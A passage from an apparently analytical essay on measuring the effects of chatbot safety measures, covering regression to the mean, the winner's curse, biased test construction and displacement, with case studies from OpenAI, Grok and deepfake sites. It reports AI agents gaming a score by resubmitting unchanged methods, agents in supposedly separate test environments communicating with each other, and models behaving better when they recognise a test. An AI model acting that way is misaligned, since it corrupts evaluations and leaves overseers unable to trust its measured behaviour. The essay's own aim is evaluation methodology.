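Other experiments keep labels away from the comparison group. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), half of a representative sample of British adults saw an article with an AI label and the other half saw it without one. The label made the article seem less accurate. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-generated message about a policy. Some were told that an AI model had written it, some that a human expert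 had, and the rest were told nothing about its author. The label made no significant difference to how persuasive the message was.

These comparisons are sound because people in the unlabelled group never see a label, but for the same reason the comparisons cannot show how labels affect the rest of a feed. To find out whether labels reduce deception overall, a social network has to compare a group that sees labels on some posts with a group that sees none, and measure belief in all the posts.

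### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot's design affects its users' wellbeing. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine arms, which combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice and an emotionally engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal and open-ended). Questionnaires measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

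The researchers call text and open-ended conversation their control conditions, but people in those arms also used ChatGPT every day. The trial can therefore compare versions of the chatbot only with each other, not with having no chatbot.

Over the four weeks, loneliness fell slightly across the arms, and so did time spent with other people. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether ChatGPT comforted people or drew them away from their friends. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could explain both changes. After a holiday, for example, people see less of their relatives, and those who spent it alone may feel less lonely.

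Repeated questioning is another possibility, since people may answer differently when they see the same questions about loneliness again.

Regression to the mean could also have contributed, if people were more willing to sign up for daily conversations when they felt lonelier than usual. Participants who started 1 point lonelier than others on the four-point scale finished about 0.88 points lonelier, so about 12% of the difference disappeared. At that rate, if a sample started 0.2 points lonelier than the population it came from, its average loneliness would fall by about 0.02 points without any chatbot, which is also the paper's coefficient for the overall fall. Regression explains the fall in socialising less well, because people recovering from a lonely spell would presumably see more of their friends.

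On average, these explanations would affect all nine randomised arms equally, so none of them accounts for differences between the arms. Fang and colleagues found that people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people with text, after adjusting for how long people used it each day. This is not a simple comparison of randomised arms, because daily use itself depended on the arm. It averaged 4.35 minutes with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice.

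Adjusting for something that the treatment changes can undo the benefit of random assignment. Suppose the voice has no effect on loneliness but makes everybody talk for 2 minutes longer. Suppose also that lonelier people talk more, with each extra minute corresponding to 0.03 points more loneliness. Somebody who uses the voice for 6 minutes would have used text for only 4. The adjustment compares this person with people who used text for 6 minutes, who are 0.06 points lonelier. The voice then wrongly appears to reduce loneliness by 0.06 points.

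The trial's figures make it a serious possibility that adjusting for daily use produced the voices' apparent benefit. Heavier users were lonelier, with a coefficient of 0.03. If that is per minute of daily use, adjusting for the extra time spent with the voices could produce an apparent benefit of about 0.04 points for the neutral voice and 0.05 for the engaging one. The reported benefits were 0.04 and 0.03. Comparing the arms without adjusting for daily use would avoid this problem, and would also include any harm the voices do by making people talk for longer.

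The results for dependence have another weakness, because the researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after participants had used the chatbot for a week. If the engaging voice had made people more dependent during that week, adjusting for this first measurement would remove part of the effect.

In the same trial, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, even after adjusting for their levels at the start. Heavy use may be harmful, but participants chose how long to talk beyond the five minutes, and somebody whose month was going badly may have talked to ChatGPT more because of it.

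### A companion chatbot against word games

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play online word games such as Wordle. Both groups did their activity for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days, answered the same surveys, sent in screenshots as proof and could earn the same bonuses, so neither the season nor the routine of taking part can explain a difference between them.

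Among the 155 people who completed the study, those who used Replika and those who played word games did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect. The result makes a large effect within three weeks unlikely. However, if the word games also made people feel a little less lonely, the effect of Replika compared with no daily activity would be larger.

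The chatbot group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week (1.95 against 1.46 on a five-point scale) and after two weeks (1.94 against 1.49). By day 21 there was no significant difference. The effect could be real but temporary. It could also be chance, because Guingrich and Graziano compared the groups on five outcomes at up to four dates, and that many comparisons can easily produce a significant result by chance. The second difference adds little evidence to the first, because the same people were answering a week later.

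Guingrich and Graziano place more weight on a pattern within the chatbot group. People who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported that it had affected their relationships more (a correlation of 0.52). The trial did not randomise how humanlike people found Replika, so the correlation may reflect what sort of people they were. In the word-game group, people who rated the games as more humanlike also reported larger effects on their relationships (a correlation of 0.33). A game like Wordle is unlikely to affect relationships by seeming human, so some people probably give stronger answers to all such questions. This could account for part of the correlation in the chatbot group.

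Control groups can also be free to use chatbots. Guingrich and Graziano mention an earlier trial whose control group kept using AI and the internet as usual. That comparison measures the effect of additional chatbot use on people who may already use chatbots a lot.

Three or four weeks may be too short for a chatbot to change somebody's friendships. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users about a year apart. It found that sustained use of chatbots as companions predicted lower wellbeing, and that less contact with other people accounted for this. But the users chose whether to keep using the chatbot, and people who were becoming isolated may have had more reason to. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers used a statistical model to adjust for this dropout, but the adjustment cannot make people who kept using the chatbot comparable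 with those who stopped.

### Reminders and crisis prompts

Some protective measures start only when a user shows signs of trouble. A chatbot might suggest a break after a very long session, or give a helpline number when someone mentions suicide. These measures are especially prone to regression to the mean, because an extreme reading triggers them.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that users spend an average of 30 minutes a day with a chatbot, and that the correlation between one day and the next is 0.5. People who spend 90 minutes on Monday will then average about 60 on Tuesday without any reminder. If the company reminds all of them to take a break and they average 54 minutes on Tuesday, the reminder appears to have reduced their use by 36 minutes. If the company had reminded only a random half of them, the other half would have averaged 60 minutes, and comparing the two halves would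 have shown that the reminder reduced use by 6 minutes.

Even this comparison can mislead if the company sees only its own records. Users who get the reminder may close the app and continue the conversation with another chatbot. The same problem arises with parental controls, since a teenager who reaches the limit on one phone can borrow a friend's. A trial therefore has to measure total use, perhaps by asking participants or recording activity on all their devices.

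Crisis prompts are harder to test because a company can hardly withhold a helpline number from half of the users who mention suicide. It could randomly assign two versions of the prompt and compare how many people call the helpline or feel safer a day later. That would show which version works better, but not whether either is better than no prompt.

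## Before-and-after tests of changes to models

Tests that involve no users are easier to run, because a developer can put the same prompts to a chatbot before and after a change. Developers often start with prompts that drew bad answers. They retrain the model or add a filter, run those prompts again and report how far failures have fallen. Regression to the mean accounts for some of that fall. Developers usually still have the old model, and can estimate how much by running the same prompts through it again.

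### Rerunning the unchanged model

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot gives harmful answers to 200 of 5,000 risky prompts. After retraining, it gives harmful answers to 60 of those 200, so failures appear to have fallen by 70%. The developer then reruns the old model on the same 200 prompts, and it gives harmful answers to 90. The fair comparison is between 90 and 60, a fall of one third. Of the 140 failures that disappeared, regression to the mean accounts for 110 and retraining for 30.

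The old model has to produce new answers, with the same settings and grader as the new model. Repeating both runs a few times is worthwhile because the count of 90 depends partly on luck.

Regression to the mean is stronger when failures are rare. In *Beyond the Mean*, Llama 3 answered 37% of exam questions correctly, and the reliability of a single answer was 0.78. By the formula for scores, it would get about 8% of the missed questions right if asked them again. With the same reliability but a failure rate of 5%, about 21% of the failures would disappear on the second try. Harmful answers are usually much rarer than wrong answers in a hard exam, so a larger share of them should disappear when the same prompts are repeated.

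Stability also varies by topic. Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers got the same label. By this standard, 89% of copyright-related requests were unstable, but none of the 15 prompts about self-harm were. A developer who retrained a model to refuse copyright requests could therefore see a large improvement just from rerunning the test.

Developers also retest prompts that the old model handled well, to check that a change has not broken anything. Regression to the mean makes the new model look worse in these tests, because the old model passed some of the prompts by luck. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) examines whether similarities between prompts can help to find such cases, which pass a brief test but fail when researchers run them many times.

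Comparing models on single runs mistakes some luck for real change and misses some real changes. When the two Llama models in *Beyond the Mean* answered each question once, the answers to 329 questions changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Ten answers per question showed that 83 of these 329 had not reliably changed. They also showed 425 reliable changes, 179 of which the single answers had missed.

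### Prompts chosen to defeat one model

A rerun exposes failures that were due to chance, but it does not correct for weaknesses peculiar to the model whose failures were collected. Suppose two chatbots each fail on 10% of all prompts, mostly on different ones. A researcher collects 100 prompts on which chatbot A always fails, and chatbot B fails on 20 of them. B appears five times as safe. Rerunning A does not change this result, because A fails on all 100 again. If the researcher had collected B's failures instead, A would have looked safer.

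In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this bias with 18 language models. They used one model at a time to remove the easy questions from four datasets, then tested all 18 on the remaining questions. On one dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After the researchers filtered it with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Guessing would give about 33%.

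The filtered questions were harder for every capable model, but especially for the one used to filter them. Almost every model fell several places in the ranking on questions filtered with its own base model, and none rose. Phang and colleagues had trained the filtering version and the tested version separately, so the two shared a base model but not the random variation of a particular training run. The weakness must therefore have come largely from the base model. A retrained chatbot may inherit such weaknesses from its predecessor, which would put it at a disadvantage against a rival when both are tested on the predecessor's failures.

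The filter also tended to select questions on which human annotators had disagreed. Some of the models' "failures" may therefore have been reasonable answers to ambiguous questions, or correct answers that the answer key marked as wrong. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and advise against judging a dataset's difficulty by the score of the model used to build it.

Researchers still build tests from questions that models get wrong. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) wanted *Humanity's Last Exam* to be a very hard academic test, so they rejected any question that leading models answered correctly. This rule partly explains those models' low scores. If one of them gets some of the questions right on a later attempt, it hasn't necessarily improved.

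Newer work suggests that the bias towards or against particular models is avoidable. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) built a safety benchmark with the help of several models, then rebuilt it once without the Llama models and once without Gemma. It found no significant bias in either case. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) used AI models to write security tests for code. It compared the models that had written the tests with neutral models and found no systematic advantage or disadvantage.

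These results do not contradict those of Phang and colleagues, who filtered with one model at a time. A prompt that defeats several different models is less likely to exploit the quirks of one. But both newer papers are about comparing models, and a benchmark can rank models fairly while still exaggerating how often all of them fail.

Comparing two versions of the same chatbot raises a related problem, because retraining can replace old weaknesses with new ones. Prompts that made the old version fail will reveal few of the new weaknesses. To find them, the developer has to search the new version as thoroughly as the old one, or test both on prompts chosen without regard to how either version responds.

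### OpenAI's tests of sensitive conversations

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, a version of GPT-5, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives three kinds of evidence. The company estimated the change in live traffic, ran automated tests on hard cases, and asked clinicians to compare the new model with GPT-4o, an older one. The column on the fall in failures is calculated from the scores before it:

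| Topic | Live traffic: fall in responses below OpenAI's standard | Hard cases: share meeting the standard, before and after | Hard cases: fall in failures | Clinicians: fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar conditions | 65% | 27% to 92% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% to 91% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | About 80% | 50% to 97% | 94% | 42% |

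OpenAI chose the hard cases because they were likely to produce bad responses, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) adds that the tests for mental health and emotional reliance were new. OpenAI built them around cases that its existing models handled badly, then ran them on both the August and October versions of the model.

That run of the August version may already account for regression to the mean. If OpenAI found the failures first and then ran the August version on the same prompts again, the 27% already reflects prompts that had failed only by chance the first time. If it used the same answers both to choose the cases and to score the August version, the 27% is too low. OpenAI does not say which it did. Even if it reused the answers, regression alone could hardly explain a rise from 27% to 92%, because almost all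 of the August version's failures would have had to happen by chance. The October version is very probably much better on these cases.

It's less clear how far the improvement extends beyond the tests. OpenAI used the same detailed guides to desirable behaviour to train the model and measure its progress, so the model may have learned what the graders reward. The tests also focus on the August version's weaknesses and may miss new ones in the October version.

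OpenAI also tested both versions on nine other kinds of disallowed content, such as hate speech and extremism, and the addendum's scores for these provide a rough comparison group. Scores rose in eight of the nine categories, and the average gain across all nine was 5 percentage points, compared with an average of 7 points in two older tests of self-harm. Much of the improvement on self-harm could therefore have come from a general change in the model rather than from work on that topic. However, training on sensitive conversations may have improved the other categories too, in which case subtracting their average gain from the self-harm gain would underestimate the effect of that training.

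On the new tests, scores rose by 65 points for mental health and 47 for emotional reliance. OpenAI aimed the update at these problems, but it had also built the tests from its models' failures, so the comparison cannot separate the update's effect from regression to the mean.

The live-traffic estimates avoid selection on failure, but they have no control group. The figure for self-harm reflects both the new model and other safeguards that OpenAI introduced over the period. The company had also begun to send some sensitive conversations to safer models. Such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so a change in which ones the company detects can look like a change in the model.

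Suppose a detector finds 100 severe conversations, of which 30% go badly, and 100 mild ones, of which 5% go badly. The overall failure rate is 17.5%. If the detector later finds 300 mild conversations and the same 100 severe ones, the overall rate falls to about 11%, even though the chatbot responds exactly as before.

The clinicians' results are the hardest to reconcile with the automated tests. On mental health, clinicians found 39% fewer undesired responses from the October version than from GPT-4o. If the August version was at least as good as GPT-4o on the conversations they saw, they would have found that undesired responses fell by at most 39% between August and October, compared with 89% in the automated test. The August version may have been worse than GPT-4o, or the clinicians may have seen different conversations or applied stricter standards than the automated test did. The clinicians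 also agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

OpenAI's evidence supports the claim that the update reduced the failures it was designed to reduce, but it does not establish how much the new model alone improved ordinary sensitive conversations, or whether users were better off. To better estimate the model's effect on those conversations, OpenAI could take a random sample of them from August, have both versions answer the last message in each, and ask clinicians to grade the answers without knowing which version wrote them. This would still not show how a user would have replied to the new model, or how the conversation would have continued.

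OpenAI did make a direct comparison of this kind for a later feature, "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between ChatGPT with the summaries and ChatGPT without them. This comparison removes the effect of any trend over time, but it tests whether the feature makes everyday chats worse rather than whether it helps in a crisis.

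### The winner's curse

Developers rarely try only one fix. If they try many and report the best score, that score will usually be too high, a bias called the winner's curse. Suppose 150 fixes each close exactly 20% of the gap between a model's current score and a perfect one, and the error in measuring that percentage has a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of the 150 will appear to close about 33%.

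In practice, some fixes are better than others. If their true effects also have a standard deviation of 5 points, the best result will be about 39% on average, but the fix that produced it will actually close about 29%. That fix is better than the average one, but only by about half as much as it seems. This is regression to the mean again, with an unusually high score instead of an unusually low one.

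Rerunning the best-scoring fix on the same questions gives a score that isn't inflated by lucky answers in the first run. But the fix may also happen to suit those particular questions, which only a test on new questions can reveal.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents search for fixes to ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods for training a small open model, tested them on three to five benchmarks, and used the results to propose better methods. Each search lasted up to 48 hours and typically produced about 150 scored methods.

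Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the scores on those benchmarks are subject to the winner's curse. For each problem, they also held out one more benchmark that the agents never saw. The method that ranked first in the search beat the untrained model on all ten of these held-out benchmarks. Because the held-out scores had no influence on the ranking, the winner's curse does not explain this result.

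The researchers then used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, which makes the chosen method's score on it slightly too high. If they chose among three equally good methods and the measurement error was 3 points, the excess would be about 2.5 points. For a final test they used Petri, which had played no part in selection. In Petri, one AI model invents scenarios, converses with the model under test and scores its worst behaviour. Models trained with the chosen methods outperformed the untrained models on almost every problem and conversation length, which is good evidence that the methods worked beyond the benchmarks used to find them.

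One of their experiments used Petri both to guide the search for training data and to score the result. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best set produced a score of 65% on a Petri audit, against 72% for the released model. Because of this overlap, 65% is probably somewhat too high and the real gap somewhat wider.

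The winner's curse also affects the comparison with human researchers. Twenty-eight researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems, or about four per problem, and could not revise them after seeing results. If all the ideas were equally good and equally noisy, the best of 150 would beat the best of four by about 1.6 standard deviations through luck alone. Chen and colleagues trained a model three times with each human idea, which makes a lucky score even less likely. They see the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, not as a direct comparison with humans.

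Some agents deliberately exploited the noise. A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of these cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. One agent described this in its reasoning as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". One rerun, of a method that already worked well, reached the top three for its problem, but the researchers did not report any of the reruns as the chosen method.

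The choice of models could have introduced a smaller bias in the baseline scores. For each problem, Chen and colleagues picked the model with the most room to improve, so they were more likely to pick one that had scored badly by chance. If they kept that low score as the baseline, every method would look a little better than it was. Testing the untrained model again and using the new score as the baseline would correct this.

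The agents shared their results on a forum, so the 150 methods were not independent attempts, and calculations like the ones above are only approximate. Test runs can also affect each other without the researchers knowing. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found that AI agents in supposedly separate test environments had been communicating.

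### Trends across model generations

Developers often compare a new generation of models with the last one, but the two differ in much more than their safety training. A more capable model may score better on a safety test only because it interprets the questions more accurately. *Safetywashing* (2024) analysed safety benchmarks across dozens of models and found that many scores correlated strongly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. Developers could therefore present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety.

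Suppose that existing models score, on average, 0.8 points higher on a safety test for each extra point on a capability index. A new model with a new safety measure scores 10 points higher than its predecessor on the index and 12 points higher on the safety test. The capability gain alone would predict an 8-point rise on the safety test, which leaves 4 points to attribute to the safety measure.

This adjustment can remove too much. Developers may put more work into safety as their models become more capable, and the 0.8 then already includes some of the effect of that work. A gain that comes from capability can also be a real improvement in safety. A chatbot that is better at recognising a dangerous drug combination may harm fewer people, but the developer shouldn't credit a new filter for that reduction in harm.

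Graders change over time too, because many tests use one AI model to grade another, and a developer may replace the grader when a better model comes out. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examined such replacements in systems that judge whether documents are relevant to a search. Newer models sometimes lost abilities that older ones had, even when they were better overall, and a major redesign of a model could severely disrupt an existing grading system.

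Two competent graders can also disagree. Larsen had two models label the same answers from Llama 3.1. With one grader, 32% of the prompts changed label at least once over twenty runs, and with the other, 27% did. If a developer switched graders between tests of two versions of a chatbot, a difference like this could be mistaken for an effect of retraining.

Simple scoring rules can cause much larger errors. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), a rule that scored only the first character of each response gave models an average accuracy of 14% on a science test when they explained their reasoning before answering. With other prompts, the average was 80%. Searching the same explanations for the final answer raised the 14% to 76%. Safety training can also change the form of answers, for example by making a chatbot start with a warning. A crude grader might count every such answer as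 a refusal, even if it goes on to give harmful instructions.

Human graders may become stricter over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) argues that people who compare chatbots have raised their standards. It tracks votes on the same pairs of models to see whether people more often judge both answers bad as time passes. It also checks other explanations, such as harder prompts, changes to the website and unannounced changes to the models. If standards do rise, comparing this year's ratings with last year's understates progress.

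Developers can avoid most of these problems by keeping the full text of old answers, mixing them with new ones, and giving them all to the same grader at the same time. This prevents a change of grader from looking like a change in the model, though it doesn't remove a grader's biases, such as a preference for long answers.

Regrading old answers does not help if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1% of risky prompts when it recognises a test and to 10% otherwise. If the old version recognises 20% of the tests and the new version recognises 70%, the measured failure rate falls from 8.2% to 3.7%, but outside tests users still get harmful answers to 10% of risky prompts.

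Rerunning the old version would give 8.2% again and seem to confirm the improvement. In experiments with larger models, Chen and colleagues rejected any method that increased signs that the model recognised the audit. This precaution is sensible, but it depends on the model revealing that recognition. Tests that closely resemble ordinary conversations would also help, as would data from real use, despite its other weaknesses.

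### The same training without the safety component

Rerunning the old model shows what happens with no change. But a safety measure often comes with other changes, such as extra training on general conversations, which can also affect the results. Researchers can isolate the effect of the safety component with a matched training control, which is a second copy of the old model trained in the same way but without that component.

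Suppose the old model gives harmful answers to 20% of a random set of risky prompts, and the version with safety training to 8%. The control copy, which had the same amount of training on ordinary conversations, gives them to 13%. The safety component then accounts for 5 points of the 12-point fall. A before-and-after comparison can also understate the component's effect. If ordinary training weakened the model's existing safeguards and the control copy gave harmful answers to 24%, the safety component would account for 16 points, more than the 12-point fall.

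Chen and colleagues compared their methods with untrained models, so their results show each method's overall effect but not which part of it was responsible. Their best method against deception trained a small model on about 2,000 to 2,600 examples. In some, the model corrected a false statement in the prompt. In others, it followed formatting instructions or answered general questions. A matched control could use the same prompts and amount of training but replace the corrections with the model's ordinary answers. If the control model became nearly as honest, the corrections would matter less than they seem to.

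A matched control would also help explain side effects. All ten methods that Chen and colleagues reported lowered the models' scores on a test of following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. They still passed the safety check because it had so few questions that it could detect only falls of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Chance could explain any one of these falls, but probably not a fall in all ten. If a control copy lost just as much, the cause would be the additional training in general rather than the safety examples.

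A developer deciding whether to release the new version doesn't need this control. It can compare the new version with the old one, since users will get all the changes together. The control matters more when another developer wants to adopt only the safety component, or when a company claims that a particular technique made its model safer.

The same idea applies to changes that involve no training. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) tested whether small models can correct their own answers using hints they generate themselves. As a control, the researchers left out the hint, told the model that its answer was wrong and asked for another. Accuracy rose by an average of only 2.45%, so a much larger gain with hints would be hard to attribute to the second attempt alone. This control differs from a plain rerun because a model told that its answer to a yes-or-no question was wrong can switch to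 the other answer.

Researchers need to repeat the training for both the treated copy and the control, since two runs of the same procedure can give different results. Chen and colleagues tested the parts of their system by removing one at a time. The agents closed 23.3% of the gap on flattery with the complete system and 17.1% without the forum. In another comparison, they closed 29.4% with the complete system and 20.7% without a review of earlier research. Each figure comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues call the results only suggestive. If both comparisons measured the gap in the same way, two runs of the complete system differed by 6.1 percentage points, about as much as the 6.2 points apparently lost by removing the forum.

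## Safety measures observed after deployment

When a company restricts a feature for all its users at once, or a website closes, researchers have to use other weeks or other websites to estimate what would have happened otherwise. They can't repeat the same week without the change, the way a developer can rerun an old model on the same prompts. The estimate is especially hard to make when the measure follows a scandal, because the harm is then at a peak and would probably have fallen somewhat anyway, as in Connecticut. Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT is easier to study because the regulator acted over privacy, not over anything the researchers measured.

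### Grok's image limits

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X, where users could ask it to edit photographs. On 31 December 2025 Musk shared a picture it had made of him in a bikini, and many users began asking it to undress women and children. Using data from the analytics company Tweet Binder, The New York Times (2026) counted 311,762 images by Grok in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January.

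After an outcry over sexualized content, xAI had limited Grok's image generation on X to paying subscribers by 9 January, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). On 14 January X announced further measures to stop Grok from undressing real people in images (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

Both of the newspaper's counts cover days before the main restrictions, so they cannot show whether the restrictions worked. The peak would also be a misleading baseline. Grok made about 35,000 images a day before the craze and 490,000 a day during it. If the excess had halved every five days as users lost interest, Grok would have been making about 150,000 images a day after ten days, a fall of 70% without any restrictions. But the craze might have kept growing, since news reports told more people what Grok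 could do. In that case, a comparison with the peak would understate the effect of the restrictions.

A longer series of daily counts would help distinguish these possibilities. The subscription rule would be a more likely cause if the counts dropped suddenly on 9 January than if they had already been falling for days. Counts from another image generator over the same weeks could show whether interest was fading everywhere or users had switched generators.

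The research group AI Forensics sampled Grok's images on X before and after the first limit. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) found that 53% of 20,000 images collected from 25 December to 1 January contained people in minimal attire. *Grok Unleashed Updated* (AI Forensics, 2026) found that the share was below 10% by 13–14 January. AI Forensics interpreted the drop as a sign that X had introduced some safeguards.

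That is plausible, but Grok's users on X had changed too. Verified users generated 22% of images before the first limit and virtually all of them afterwards. If 10% of verified users' images and 65% of everyone else's had shown people in minimal attire from the start, the overall share would have been 53% before the limit, and the subscription rule alone would have cut it to 10%. Comparing only verified users' images before and after would remove this problem.

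The share of images showing people in minimal attire also does not measure how many images were made. If verified users had carried on as before and nobody else had subscribed, the rule would have cut the number of images by 78%, even if that share had stayed at 53%.

Other counts from early January use different definitions, so they can't simply replace the missing ones. The Decoder reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that 65% of Grok's images were sexualised. Comparing that estimate with AI Forensics' later figure for minimal attire would mix a change in Grok's output with a change in what the researchers counted. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, but that figure comes from a single day near the peak.

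The harm also continued outside Grok's public account. Bloomberg reported that people without a subscription could still make pictures in the separate Grok app. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that Grok's website and app could produce far more explicit images than Grok did on X. LexisNexis' *Elon Musk's Grok still produces sexualised images at times* reports that nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot after the second set of restrictions. They found that the flood of sexualised images on the public account had stopped, but the chatbot still made them when asked, even after warnings that the people shown did not consent.

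These tests show that the harm continued in the app, but not that it moved there from X, because they don't include a count of the app's images before 9 January. Outsiders would find it hard to make such a count because images made in an app can stay private, whereas Grok posted its images on X publicly. If users did switch to the app, the figures for X would improve, but researchers would be unable to see most of the remaining harm.

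### The closure of MrDeepfakes

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for displacement directly. MrDeepfakes, one of the largest websites for sexual deepfakes made without consent, shut down on 5 May 2025 after losing a service provider. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated the vote and the closure as one event because they were too close together to separate. They counted weekly activity from November 2024 to September 2025 on 4chan and two other sites, which they do not name to avoid sending visitors there.

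For each section of a site where people shared or requested deepfakes, they built a synthetic control. This is a weighted average of the site's other pornographic sections, with weights chosen so that it follows the deepfake section as closely as possible before the event. Any gap that opens afterwards is the estimated effect. They also repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if the event had been aimed at it, to see how unusual the gap in the deepfake section was:

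| Section | Weekly measure | Average difference from the synthetic control | Rank of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
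| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

Ranking first out of 27 corresponds to a P value of 0.037. On 4chan, ranking first out of ten boards gives 0.1, the lowest value possible with so few boards. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the 4chan board, 86% asked for deepfakes, though the board is not only for deepfakes.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the law and the closure mainly moved activity between sites instead of reducing it. Their data are good evidence that deepfake activity on these sites did not collapse, but weaker evidence that the event caused the increases.

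On Website A, the increase began in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote, so something other than the closure was probably already raising activity. Users may have anticipated the law or reacted to a 16 March deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the start of the event back to mid-March, the average gap in posts rose slightly, from 737 to 763. If the increase had begun only in late April, the six extra weeks without an effect would have lowered the average to about 585, though this estimate is rough because they also refitted the synthetic control.

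General growth in AI-generated pornography could have caused the rise in posts tagged "AI-generated" on Website B. The synthetic control is made up of other kinds of pornography, so it accounts for changes in a site's overall popularity but not for a trend specific to AI. The tagged posts dipped slightly until mid-June and then rose sharply, which is rather late for people who had lost their usual site in early May. A section for AI-generated pictures of fictional people would be a useful comparison, because the growth of AI tools would affect it too, but the law would give its users less reason to leave.

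The increases also look too large for displacement alone. An earlier study counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes, or about 134 a week over the site's seven years. Website A's weekly posts alone rose by more than five times that number. Even if MrDeepfakes had been three times as busy as usual when it closed, its posts would account for just over half of the increase on Website A. People may post more after they move, but a trend already under way is at least as likely to explain the rest.

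The estimated increase could also be too low, because people who moved to Website A may have posted in its other sections too, which would raise the synthetic control. Finding out whether the closure reduced the total would require weekly counts from both MrDeepfakes and the sites its users moved to.

Researchers also have to check the places where activity may have moved. *No Easy Way Out* (2023), a study of an earlier campaign against the harassment forum Kiwi Farms, found that activity shifted to the forum's own channels on the messaging service Telegram, while activity on a rival forum, Lolcow Farm, soon returned to its previous level. A researcher who had checked only Lolcow Farm would have found no displacement.

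Counts of what moved to other sites can also be hard to interpret without a measure of use. Civitai, a site where people share image-generating models, banned deepfakes of real people in 2025. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites reports that about 5,000 deepfake models then moved to Hugging Face, another model-sharing site. This count shows that the models survived, but not how many people found them or how many pictures they made with them. If downloads fell by 90%, the ban would have achieved a lot even though no models had disappeared.

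### Character.AI and under-18s

In October 2025 the chatbot company Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its AI characters. Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*, reports that several lawsuits had accused the company of endangering children. The company first limited under-18s to two hours a day. The full ban began on 25 November, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator.

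The published figures are not enough to measure the effect of Character.AI's ban. According to Dataconomy (2025), use by under-18s had already declined noticeably after the company introduced earlier safety features. If that decline was still continuing, a comparison of September with December would overstate the ban's effect. Jones, in *Teens are upset that they can't speak to Character.AI chatbots anymore*, cites about 184 million monthly visits to the company's website, but this single raw figure covers all ages and excludes the app.

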